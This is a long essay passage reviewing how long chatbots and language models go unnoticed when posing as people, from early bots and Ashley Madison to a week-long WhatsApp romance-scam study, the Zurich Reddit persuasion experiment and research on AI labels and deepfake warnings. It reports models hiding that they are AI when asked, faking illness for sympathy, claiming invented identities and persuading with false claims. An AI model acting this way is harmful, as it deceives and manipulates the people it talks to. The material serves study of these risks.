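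After two months Epstein was concerned, though in his words "not suspicious exactly". She never telephoned and was vague about meeting. She kept writing about her mother and her friends, and didn't respond when he mentioned Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown. In January she described a walk in the park in Nizhny Novgorod. Epstein looked up the weather there and found it had been about −11°C, with heavy snow. When he asked her about this, she ignored the question too.

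He now read the letters carefully and saw that they rarely responded to what he had written. So he sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother. By his account, he had been writing to a program for nearly four months. Later retellings, such as Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, give the figure as four months.

Epstein says he was fooled because of wishful thinking and because Ivana's English led him to expect little of her letters. Letters take longer to write, and he may have read only a few each week, so he can't have had as many chances to catch her as the man at Drake, who got 160 replies in one evening. The time between letters also made it easier to forget that the last one hadn't answered his question.

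Epstein inferred that Ivana was a program. Nobody confessed, and his test showed only that nobody had read that particular letter. A human swindler who sent the same letters to dozens of men would also have failed the test, and would have had good reasons not to telephone. Epstein may well be right, but his case is weaker evidence about chatbots than the logs of MGonz and Julia, whose creators knew exactly what had produced the replies. He told the radio programme Radiolab that there had been a second case, which he had never made public.

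### Ashley Madison

Ashley Madison, a dating website for people who want affairs, deceived people like this on a large scale. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit, *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the company's staff made fake "engager profiles" from the details and photographs of members who had been inactive for at least a year. In 2014 there were 28,417 of these profiles, all but three of them female. The company used them to send winks, automated replies and stock messages to members who hadn't paid. Many of these members then bought full membership so that they could write back. Internet and Technology Law cites the news site Gizmodo's higher figure of more than 70,000 female bots.

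The FTC alleged in a lawsuit that customers had no way to tell the fake profiles from real ones. This may be true of the profiles themselves, but nobody tested the claim. The company's owner agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle this and other charges, according to the FTC (2016), and Fortune (2016) reports that it neither admitted nor denied them.

Very little of the deception depended on conversation. A wink can't contain an inhuman mistake, and a stock message that a person wrote may not contain one either. A customer had to pay before he could ask a question that might expose the profile. Members who wanted a secret affair were also unlikely to compare notes the way Julia's neighbours did.

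The complaint gives August 2014 as the end of the practice, but it doesn't give a start date or record how long any one man was fooled. The company stopped using the profiles, but apparently not because customers had detected the bots. Most of the public heard about the profiles only after hackers published the company's data in the summer of 2015.

### Judges who had been warned

The Loebner Prize gave similar programs a much harder audience. In the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, ten members of the public with no special knowledge of computers talked to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. They then ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

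On average, the judges ranked both people above every program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that the judges mistook a program for a person 8 times out of a possible 60, or 13 per cent. They also mistook one of the people, a woman who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine three times, or 15 per cent of their verdicts on people. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

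The rules favoured the programs, because each conversation had to keep to one topic and judges weren't allowed to use "trickery or guile". The scoring may also have produced an error or two. The organisers had told the judges that there were at least two people, and broken equipment had left exactly two, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine had to call a machine a person.

Five of the eight errors concerned the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Its replies were often nonsense, but the topic made nonsense easy to excuse. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules forbade, to see whether the program repeated it later. Epstein, who organised that contest, eventually used a similar test on Ivana.

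Later programs did somewhat better. In 2008 the best entry, Elbot, fooled 3 of the 12 judges. That 25 per cent is close to the rate at which warned judges in recent experiments still pick ELIZA over a real person, although with so few judges Elbot's true success rate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. Even with a warning, then, a crude program fools some people, but most see through it within minutes by noticing the kinds of repetition and evasion that Barry put up with for thirteen days.

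A Smithsonian Magazine contributor who took part in a later contest as one of the humans recalls a chatbot that said it was happily married and later said it was still looking for love. This is the same kind of mistake as the one about the pilot's dead brother, and someone already looking for a machine would easily notice it.

### Why the long conversations lasted

Most of the long deceptions involved strong feelings. Epstein hoped for a girlfriend, and Barry and the customers of Ashley Madison wanted sex. The man at Drake was angry and wanted to win. Humphrys considers a later program, Jake Kaufman's Jenny18, even more effective than his own. In 2001 and 2002 it posed on public chat channels as a young woman who wanted to talk about sex, and men in the logs believed in it at the most intimate moments. Kaufman wrote about 500 ways for it to express confusion, which must have made it much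 less repetitive than MGonz.

Feelings probably matter partly because they keep people in the conversation. Lara, who wanted nothing from Julia, got bored and left. Barry had a reason to come back after every strange answer, and each time he needed an explanation that let him keep believing Julia was human.

The better-designed programs supplied an excuse for their mistakes. Ivana posed as a foreigner, Goostman posed as a boy from Odessa, and Weintraub's program was whimsical. An excuse can work even on experts who have been warned. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Shieber recounts that psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid people often ignore a question or change the subject, and so did PARRY. Weizenbaum mocked the result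 by proposing a model of an autistic patient that never responded at all, and so didn't need a computer.

Slow exchanges helped Ivana, but they can't be essential, because MGonz answered in seconds and Julia's speed was what made Barry suspicious. A more general feature of these cases is that people had no human answers to compare with the chatbot's. A Loebner judge could compare a program's answers with a real person's, but Epstein had only Ivana's letters, and nothing to show him what a real woman in Nizhny Novgorod would have written about Putin.

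Nobody had warned the victims either, which Humphrys thinks was crucial. Friends who knew about MGonz had short, dull conversations with it. The program later appeared on a web page where visitors knew what it was, and one of them told it in three messages in a row that it was simply responding to stimuli.

### The people who left

None of these cases shows how often simple chatbots fooled people. The man at Drake is famous because he kept talking to MGonz. In March and April 1989, several friends and strangers reached MGonz without being warned that it was a chatbot and, in Humphrys's words, "backed off immediately". Their exchanges were only a few lines long and would not have been the subject of a book chapter.

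The formula for Anna's chances of catching the pilot also shows how little one such case proves. If 99 per cent of the people who meet a program leave within a minute and the other 1 per cent stay for an hour, the chance that at least one of 300 people stays is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. An author who keeps logs will almost certainly have a remarkable conversation to publish, even though the program nearly always fails.

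Callers could leave early without recognising a machine, however. Someone who met a stream of abuse may just have thought Humphrys was in a foul mood. Humphrys had tried to keep one member of the university's computing staff away from MGonz, but a missing space in the code let that person through, and they were merely baffled.

The records also miss people at the other extreme, who never realized they were talking to a chatbot. Epstein could write about Ivana because he found out what she was, and we know about Barry's courtship because Mauldin kept the log. A man who wrote to a similar chatbot for a year, then stopped because he met someone else, would not have known there was anything to report.

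## How long do language models go unnoticed?

Researchers can avoid the problem of unrecorded cases by supplying the language model themselves. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which they believe is the first study of a week-long relationship with a language model posing as a person. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. Some participants briefly doubted that it was human, but nearly all of them decided that it was.

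### A week on WhatsApp

The experiment copied the middle stage of a *romance-baiting scam*, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. The participants were mostly from a university community and thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. The rules allowed only text, so nobody could ask for a phone call or a photograph.

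Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote most of the messages. Gressel and colleagues expected people to recognize a plain chatbot quickly because it answers at once and never writes first, so they built a program around the model to hide such habits. The program waited before replying, broke long replies into short bursts, added small typing errors, restarted the conversation after a long silence and went offline at night. The model played a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and followed a daily agenda. On the fourth day it claimed to be ill to arouse sympathy. The human partners played similar characters and followed the same general plan.

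At the end of the week, the participants filled in questionnaires about both partners. They trusted the model more (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000 if people trusted both equally). The difference was clearest in emotional trust. The model also scored higher on reliability, but by too little to rule out chance. Participants had sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, and one found its company "almost addictive".

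On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the scammer's fake investment site. About ten people (46 per cent) agreed to the model's request and about four (18 per cent) to the human's. The result's strength depends on how many people agreed to both requests. Chance would produce such a gap about 3 times in 100 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, and about 18 times in 100 if none of them did. The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app that it had started to mention on day five.

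### Doubts that didn't last

Gressel and colleagues don't say how many participants had doubts. Participants usually became doubtful because of how much their partner seemed to know. One grew suspicious because the answers were so nice and caring, and asked the supposed engineer whether he was using AI to write them. He replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him.

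The person who asked the question assumed that a man was using the AI. The man who argued with MGonz had made a similar assumption. Both noticed that the words were not quite a person's own, and then imagined a person sending them.

Asking directly wouldn't have helped either. Gressel and colleagues gave their instructions to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked each whether it was an AI, using five wordings 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI. The developers had trained these models to disclose this, but a line telling them to hold a realistic conversation without revealing it overrode that training.

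The model also made mistakes that should have been much more revealing than good manners. It forgot a participant's name, and it introduced itself again to someone it had already talked to. The program's design probably explains this. Each morning the model received its character's history, the day's agenda, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. It had no other record of earlier conversations, so it would lose a participant's name if the summaries left it out.

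A person who has chatted with someone every day for most of a week is very unlikely to introduce himself again. But the model apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. Such excuses take no effort from an operator, because the model that makes the mistake can also write the apology. The sick day may have helped too, although Gressel and colleagues planned it for another purpose.

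After the questionnaires, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly. If they had all been guessing, a result at least this good would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, and think that people reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or explained away. That is plausible, but hindsight bias can't explain how they knew which of two partners to pick. The participants must have had real evidence by the end of the week, and one sentence from the researchers was enough to make them use it. But in Jones and Bergen's games, judges who were warned from the start did no better than chance against the best imitators after fifteen minutes. Different models and prompts may explain some of that difference, but a week of messages probably gives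 people much more evidence.

It isn't clear what evidence the participants used. They may have remembered the forgotten name, or they may have picked the partner who was always cheerful and always wanted to talk. The second method would have worked here because the alternative was a university employee fitting the chats in around other duties. On Anna's forum, it would mistake lonely pensioners who like writing letters for language models.

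### How far to trust the result

The main study was small, with 32 people at the start and 22 at the end. Gressel and colleagues say the other ten withdrew because of the time it took or a lack of interest, not because of anything in the study. But someone who got bored with a strangely attentive partner would count as a withdrawal rather than a detection, so the dropouts could include a few people who half noticed. Even if all ten had recognised the machine, they would have been less than a third of those who started.

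The setting also made people less suspicious than they might be elsewhere. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so in effect the university vouched for them, as nobody does for a stranger who texts a wrong number. The participants had also promised to keep writing for a week, so the model could not lose them on the first evening, when most real targets presumably stop replying.

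The choice of human partners matters more for the trust scores than for detection. The partners had six hours of training over two days and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Professional scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. So the study shows that the model could win more trust than trained beginners. Gressel and colleagues accept that their partners were probably weaker than a real syndicate's staff.

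### What the scammers already do

Members of the same team interviewed 145 scam industry insiders in Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025. Most were low-level workers, many of them trafficking victims, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader or money launderer. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text and from scripts.

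From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they spoke to from then on said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to make a rough draft sound like an upper-class professional, to translate messages into languages they didn't speak, or to write a reply to a victim's messages. None of them described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the model. The interviewers found these people through charities and personal contacts, so their answers can't show how common the practice is across the industry, but it would be odd for all 34 to mention it if it were rare.

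The victims of these operations are therefore writing to a person and a machine together. The participant who asked the engineer whether he was using AI was wrong about the experiment, but would have been right about many real scammers. This combination is harder to catch than the model in the study because a worker can delete a repeated introduction before pasting a reply. If the victim asks for a video call, the worker can also appear briefly, using software that swaps in another face.

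### Early cases in public

Outside experiments, language models have passed unnoticed since at least 2020. For about a week that autumn, an account on AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum with about 30 million members, posted answers written by GPT-3. The programmer Philip Winston noticed that the account was producing several careful paragraphs roughly once a minute, faster than anyone could type them. He traced the style to an app built on GPT-3, and the app's developer then blocked the account's access. An operator could have removed this clue with a timer, as Gressel and colleagues later did.

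A few years later, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested their own university's examiners. They invented 33 students and submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams. The markers didn't know about the test. Scarfe and colleagues reported in 2024 that the markers raised no concern about 94 per cent of the answers, and that the AI answers got better marks on average than real students' work. The markers were experts in the subject and had some reason to look out for cheating, but each read a script only once and couldn't question its author.

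### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

By far the largest known case is an experiment by an anonymous team at the University of Zurich. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers November 2024 to March 2025.

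For each post, a language model wrote 16 replies, another chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher read the winner before it was posted. The program usually waited about 15 minutes before replying. Some replies drew only on the post. For others, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. A third kind came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

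The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, and found that 43 per cent claimed some identity or experience for the writer. A reader who gave extra weight to the trauma counsellor's opinion was wrong about who wrote it and about how much it was worth as evidence.

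Replies that used personal details earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, those based on the post alone 17 per cent, and those from the model trained on successful comments 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary members' comments. The comparison somewhat favours the AI replies, because the system wrote 16 drafts for each one and ordinary members don't. The researchers also excluded every post that its author later deleted, which was more than half of the 1,061 they had answered.

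*Can AI Change Your View?* states that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. If that is right, there were no accusations in about 1,000 threads, and the true rate of accusations is unlikely to be above 1 in 350 threads. But this is the researchers' own claim, from a summary that was not peer reviewed, and users can suspect an AI without saying so. The forum has extensive rules to keep discussion civil, and many people would be reluctant to tell a self-described rape victim that she sounds like a chatbot.

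After the experiment became public, Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had detected many of the accounts, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company also said it hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a platform can find and remove a fake account without learning who made it or whether a machine wrote its comments. It can also use signs that readers never see, such as several accounts sharing a connection. Thirteen accounts were still there at the end, and Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* notes that nobody has explained why.

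The researchers themselves revealed the deception to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators told the forum's members 40 days later, on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team did not publish its results.

Hardly anyone in the forum had the full four months to notice the machines, because the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads and a typical member met just one, of about 226 words. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the machines cited outside sources more than human members do, relied less on personal experience and disagreed more. Someone can see these differences by sorting 1,500 comments into categories, but not by reading one. The researchers had also chosen the best of 16 versions and checked it, which would have removed most slips of the kind Anna saw.

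### The journalist who couldn't be paid

From April 2025, a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard sold articles to magazines and websites in Britain and the United States. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found at least six outlets that had published her, but no trace of Blanchard or of many of the people she quoted. Most of the outlets removed her articles. One of them, the free-speech magazine *Index on Censorship*, concluded that an AI appeared to have written its article.

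*Wired*, a technology magazine, published Blanchard's piece about weddings in video games on 7 May. She had answered editing notes promptly and amiably. The trouble began when she couldn't supply the details that the payments system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes the magazine's explanation that an editor, now suspicious, ran the article through two AI detectors, which both rated it as probably human. The magazine still took it down, two weeks after publication.

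Two essays stayed on the news site Business Insider for four months. The site removed them in August, two and a half hours after Tobitt asked about them.

Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called *Dispatch*, led Tobitt to the story. At the start of August, Blanchard offered him a report on Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained on human remains. Furedi thought at once that the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, though otherwise it was perfect for him. He couldn't find the town, which doesn't exist. Blanchard explained that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together from public records. When he asked to see the records, she ignored the request.

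Furedi tested the excuse, as Epstein eventually did with Ivana. He knew ChatGPT's style because he received a lot of pitches it had plainly written. He also had the advantage of being an editor, who, unlike a friend, is expected to ask for documents.

It is less clear that an inhuman mistake exposed Blanchard. Human reporters have also invented sources and whole events, some for years. A careful human fraud probably wouldn't invent a town that any editor can look up, so Gravemont looks more like a language model's work than a person's. But *Wired* caught her over a payment form, and a human using a false name would have had the same difficulty. Somebody presumably wanted the money and sent the emails, so this was probably another combination of person and machine. Nobody has established how much of the work each did.

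### A cold day in Morrisville

A case from 2026 is even harder to classify. In January, The Markup (2026) described interviewing a job candidate who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina. His answers were evasive and generic. When asked what he liked about the town, he praised the weather, then said it was freezing that day, although the temperature there was 82°F (about 28°C). The interviewer later sent a screenshot to a publication that had supposedly employed him, and someone there said he was not the man they had hired.

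The weather had also given Ivana away. It is a good test of whether people are where they claim to be, but it doesn't show whether their words come from a chatbot. The candidate may have been reading out a chatbot's answers, but a man on another continent who hadn't checked the forecast could have made the same mistake.

People in 2026 suspected machines without any researcher prompting them. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe a suspected AI, searched Reddit for such suspicions that March and found people on dating forums asking what to do when a match seems to be an AI. It also found a man complaining that a woman had taken him for a bot and stopped replying. If he was telling the truth, her suspicion was a false alarm, and nobody can tell how many of the others were too.

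### The cases together

| Setting | Time unnoticed | Who found out or told | Did an inhuman mistake give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on AskReddit, 2020 | About a week | A programmer who read its posts | No, its speed did |
| Exam answers at Reading, reported 2024 | All of the marking, for 94% of answers | The researchers | No |
| Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView, 2024–2025 | Four months, and 40 days more for ordinary members | The researchers, though Reddit had detected many accounts | No |
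| Margaux Blanchard at *Wired*, 2025 | Two weeks after publication | Staff who tried to pay her | No, her payment details did |
| Margaux Blanchard at Business Insider, 2025 | Four months | A reporter, after another editor's tip | Partly, if the invented town counts |
| WhatsApp experiment, reported 2025 | Seven days | The researchers | No, people excused the mistakes |
| Job candidate, reported 2026 | Part of an interview | The interviewer | Possibly, but he may not have used AI |

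We can't conclude from the median of these cases that a language model typically goes unnoticed for a couple of weeks, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't change that.

### Why there is no typical duration

In three of the rows, the model was still unnoticed when the study ended. The WhatsApp model, for example, went unnoticed for all seven days of its study and might have gone unnoticed for longer. Statisticians call such a figure *censored*, meaning that the true value is at least that large but unknown. Averaging censored figures with complete ones makes the average too low.

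A censored figure is still informative. The 22 participants spent a total of 154 days with the model. If none of them recognised it, and each had the same chance of doing so every day, that chance is unlikely to be above 2 per cent, because a higher one would probably have produced at least one detection. At 2 per cent a day, half of the participants would notice within about five weeks. If two of the doubters did conclude that they were writing to a machine, the same reasoning gives about two and a half weeks. Both estimates are lower limits, and they are rough because the daily chance might rise as oddities pile up, or fall as people grow fond of their correspondent. Either way, Anna's seven weeks with the pilot don't look unusually long.

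The rows also measure different things. The Reddit operation ran for four months, but each member had a few minutes with one comment. In the WhatsApp study, each person had seven days to notice. The four months at Business Insider ended when a reporter wrote to the editors, but readers who enjoyed the essays in April and never heard about the scandal may still believe Margaux Blanchard is real.

The largest gap in the evidence is the cases nobody discovered. An editor who caught an AI-written pitch about a chicken shop, and described it in City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, wondered how many such pitches he had already accepted. He can't look them up, because the successful ones look like ordinary articles. The quickest catches are missing too. Furedi doesn't reply to most pitches that ChatGPT has obviously written, and newspapers don't report emails that editors delete within seconds. The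 machines that get into the news are those that went unnoticed long enough to embarrass somebody and then failed. Some botnets, for example, gave themselves away by posting their own refusals.

These gaps can make the known durations nearly useless as a measure of how alert people are. Suppose that 1,000 operators each run a machine for six months and then quietly stop, and that every month people expose 5 per cent of the machines still running. The public hears about some 265 machines, which lasted 3.4 months on average. If people expose 10 per cent a month instead, the public hears about 469 machines, which lasted 3.2 months on average. The detection rate has doubled, but the average has hardly changed, because it depends mostly on when the operators stop. The number of exposed machines does rise, but in practice nobody knows how many machines there were to begin with.

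Scarfe and colleagues did know, because they had submitted every answer themselves, so their 94 per cent can be interpreted in a way that the durations from the news cannot. To measure duration in the same way, researchers would have to have machines correspond with people over long periods without telling them, and find out when each person notices. Asking people whether they suspect a machine would alert them to the possibility and affect their later answers. Researchers could avoid this by asking each person only once, on different days for different people.

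## Does knowing it is a machine end its influence?

Suppose Anna learns for certain that the pilot is a language model. According to the fourth step of the hopeful argument, this ends his influence on her. Whether it should do so depends on what he told her about the water. If he wrote that his brother worked for the water company and saw the test results, her only reason to believe him was that a truthful man had a well-placed brother, and neither of them exists. But if he said that the company publishes results for only three of its nine reservoirs, that claim is as true or false as before, and she can look it up.

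Telling people that a source is a machine should end the influence of its testimony, which is only as credible as the source, but it needn't affect an argument that people can check for themselves. Most experiments on disclosure have used arguments.

### Labels on arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

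Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, which could easily be chance, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Nearly 95 per cent of readers who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't ignored it. Allowing for sampling error, the AI label probably reduced the rise by no more than three points compared with the human label, and no more than two compared with no label. But older readers reacted about three points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

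Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, and told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement. They suggest that labeling a message as AI-generated might reduce its persuasiveness more if it sounded personal and human. That would make sense, because such a message is closer to testimony.

Other experiments have found that disclosing AI use lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 of them, with more than 3,000 participants in total according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), and found that trust fell whether or not people had already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that participants lost trust in the people and organisations that had used AI, and that the loss was smaller among participants who liked AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews a study by Teigen and colleagues, who found that people judged arguments significantly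 less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because readers can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in readers' views, while many of the other studies asked people what they thought of a text or its source. The same review describes a study by Böhm and colleagues in which people rated a source as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

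The effect of an AI label also depends on the setting. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A gardening forum with a few machines on it is such a mixture, so a label might have more effect there than in the policy experiment. It might also lead readers to trust unlabeled machines more, because they may assume that anything without a label comes from a person.

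### What the machine is for

Knowing that a machine wrote something is different from knowing why it was written, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the two separately in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

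| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98 or 99 per cent of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so almost nobody learned anything from the label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone learns that a supposed person is a machine, but good evidence that a machine can change people's minds without passing as a person.

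Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the shift, but the chatbot still moved people by six points. People who saw the disclosure argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Everyone already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the disclosure mostly added details, such as the instruction to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which detail mattered. Some people may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to look easily led.

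Knowing about a motive made less difference when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let about 2,000 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People using the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, picked a sponsored book 22 per cent of the time. When the chatbot was instructed to push sponsored books, 61 per cent picked one. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each sponsored book lowered this only to 56 per cent. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect could also be as large as about 12 percentage points.

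Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and offered them a second chance to take a dollar instead. In the groups where the chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. The warning may have done so little because a sponsored book can still be a good book and little was at stake. People who learn that a political chatbot is hiding its aim have more reason to suspect that it left out the other side.

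Discovering that the retired harbour pilot was invented would also suggest to Anna that someone had a motive beyond discussing black spot. If she draws that inference, the discovery is more like being told the machine's instructions than seeing a label that says it is a machine. But she would have to guess what the instructions were, and if she decides that he was after her savings, she might never connect them with the water company. In these experiments, nobody found out partway through that a friend was a machine, so the size of this effect is unknown.

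### Warnings on fake evidence

A deepfake of a confession is closer to the brother's testimony, because it gives viewers no reason to believe anything once they know that a program made it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard such a video once they know it is fake.

In two of their three experiments, viewers watched a local official called John Carter, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that this specific video was a deepfake. A comparison group saw a version in which noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, on a scale with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answers.

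In the second experiment, 86 per cent of those who saw the deepfake without a warning called Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47 per cent of those who got the specific warning and 10 per cent of the comparison group. The warning removed about half of the video's effect. Some of the remaining effect might come from people who didn't believe the warning, but in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake still relied on the video to find Carter guilty. The third experiment, with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, gave a similar result.

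Clark and Lewandowsky mention an explanation for this that would not make the viewers irrational. Carter and the scandal were fictional, and viewers had almost nothing to judge him by except the video. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film, whose confession counts even though it is acted. Jurors and voters, by contrast, deal with real people and have other evidence.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave people more information, although their case was also fictional. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, participants read statements about a hit-and-run accident, and most of them then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake, and its content therefore probably false, clearly lowered viewers' belief in his guilt,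 but they still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did. When the researchers gave the warning and also introduced the witness as having several fraud convictions, the accusation still had about half the effect it had with a respectable witness and no warning.

One explanation is that people dislike gaps in a story. If they reject the accusation against the politician, they no longer know who hit the victim and drove away, so they keep the only answer they have. Anna would have the same difficulty if her tap water had started to taste odd before the pilot offered his explanation. Telling her why the water tastes odd would then do more to change her mind than telling her what the pilot is.

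A deepfake can also damage someone's reputation even when viewers know it is fake. PsyPost describes research in two countries in which viewers largely recognized deepfakes of politicians as fake but still thought less of the politicians after watching them.

Warnings reduce the influence of fake evidence, but much of that influence remains. Warnings can also make people distrust real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a real video of Carter's confession, the share of people who found him guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 per cent.

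### When nobody says who is writing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders, covering four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

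The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points. After eight more hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

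The researchers didn't ask people during the study whether they thought their partner was an AI, because the question could have affected later conversations. The results therefore can't directly show what effect disclosure would have had. But the AI's replies were an obvious clue, since it wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that wrote about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the fast version, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive and only equalled the coached debaters. This doesn't mean that people prefer a machine, because the fast version also made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 for the slow one, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well. But any penalty for seeming inhuman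 must have been smaller than the benefit of the extra claims.

People were also poor judges of those claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. An inhuman mistake that reveals a machine, such as a dead brother driving a car, at least looks wrong to a careful reader, whereas a false statistic about housing looks just like a true one.

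Time weakened the effect more than any label did. When the researchers asked people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with a stranger, human or AI, had little lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test a correspondent who writes most days and can repeat the same arguments.

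### Asking the machine whether it is right

People who know they are using an AI can question it, and careful users do. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, who questioned GPT-4 while using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues went through all 4,339 of their prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 were apparently the ones who challenged the model's answers.

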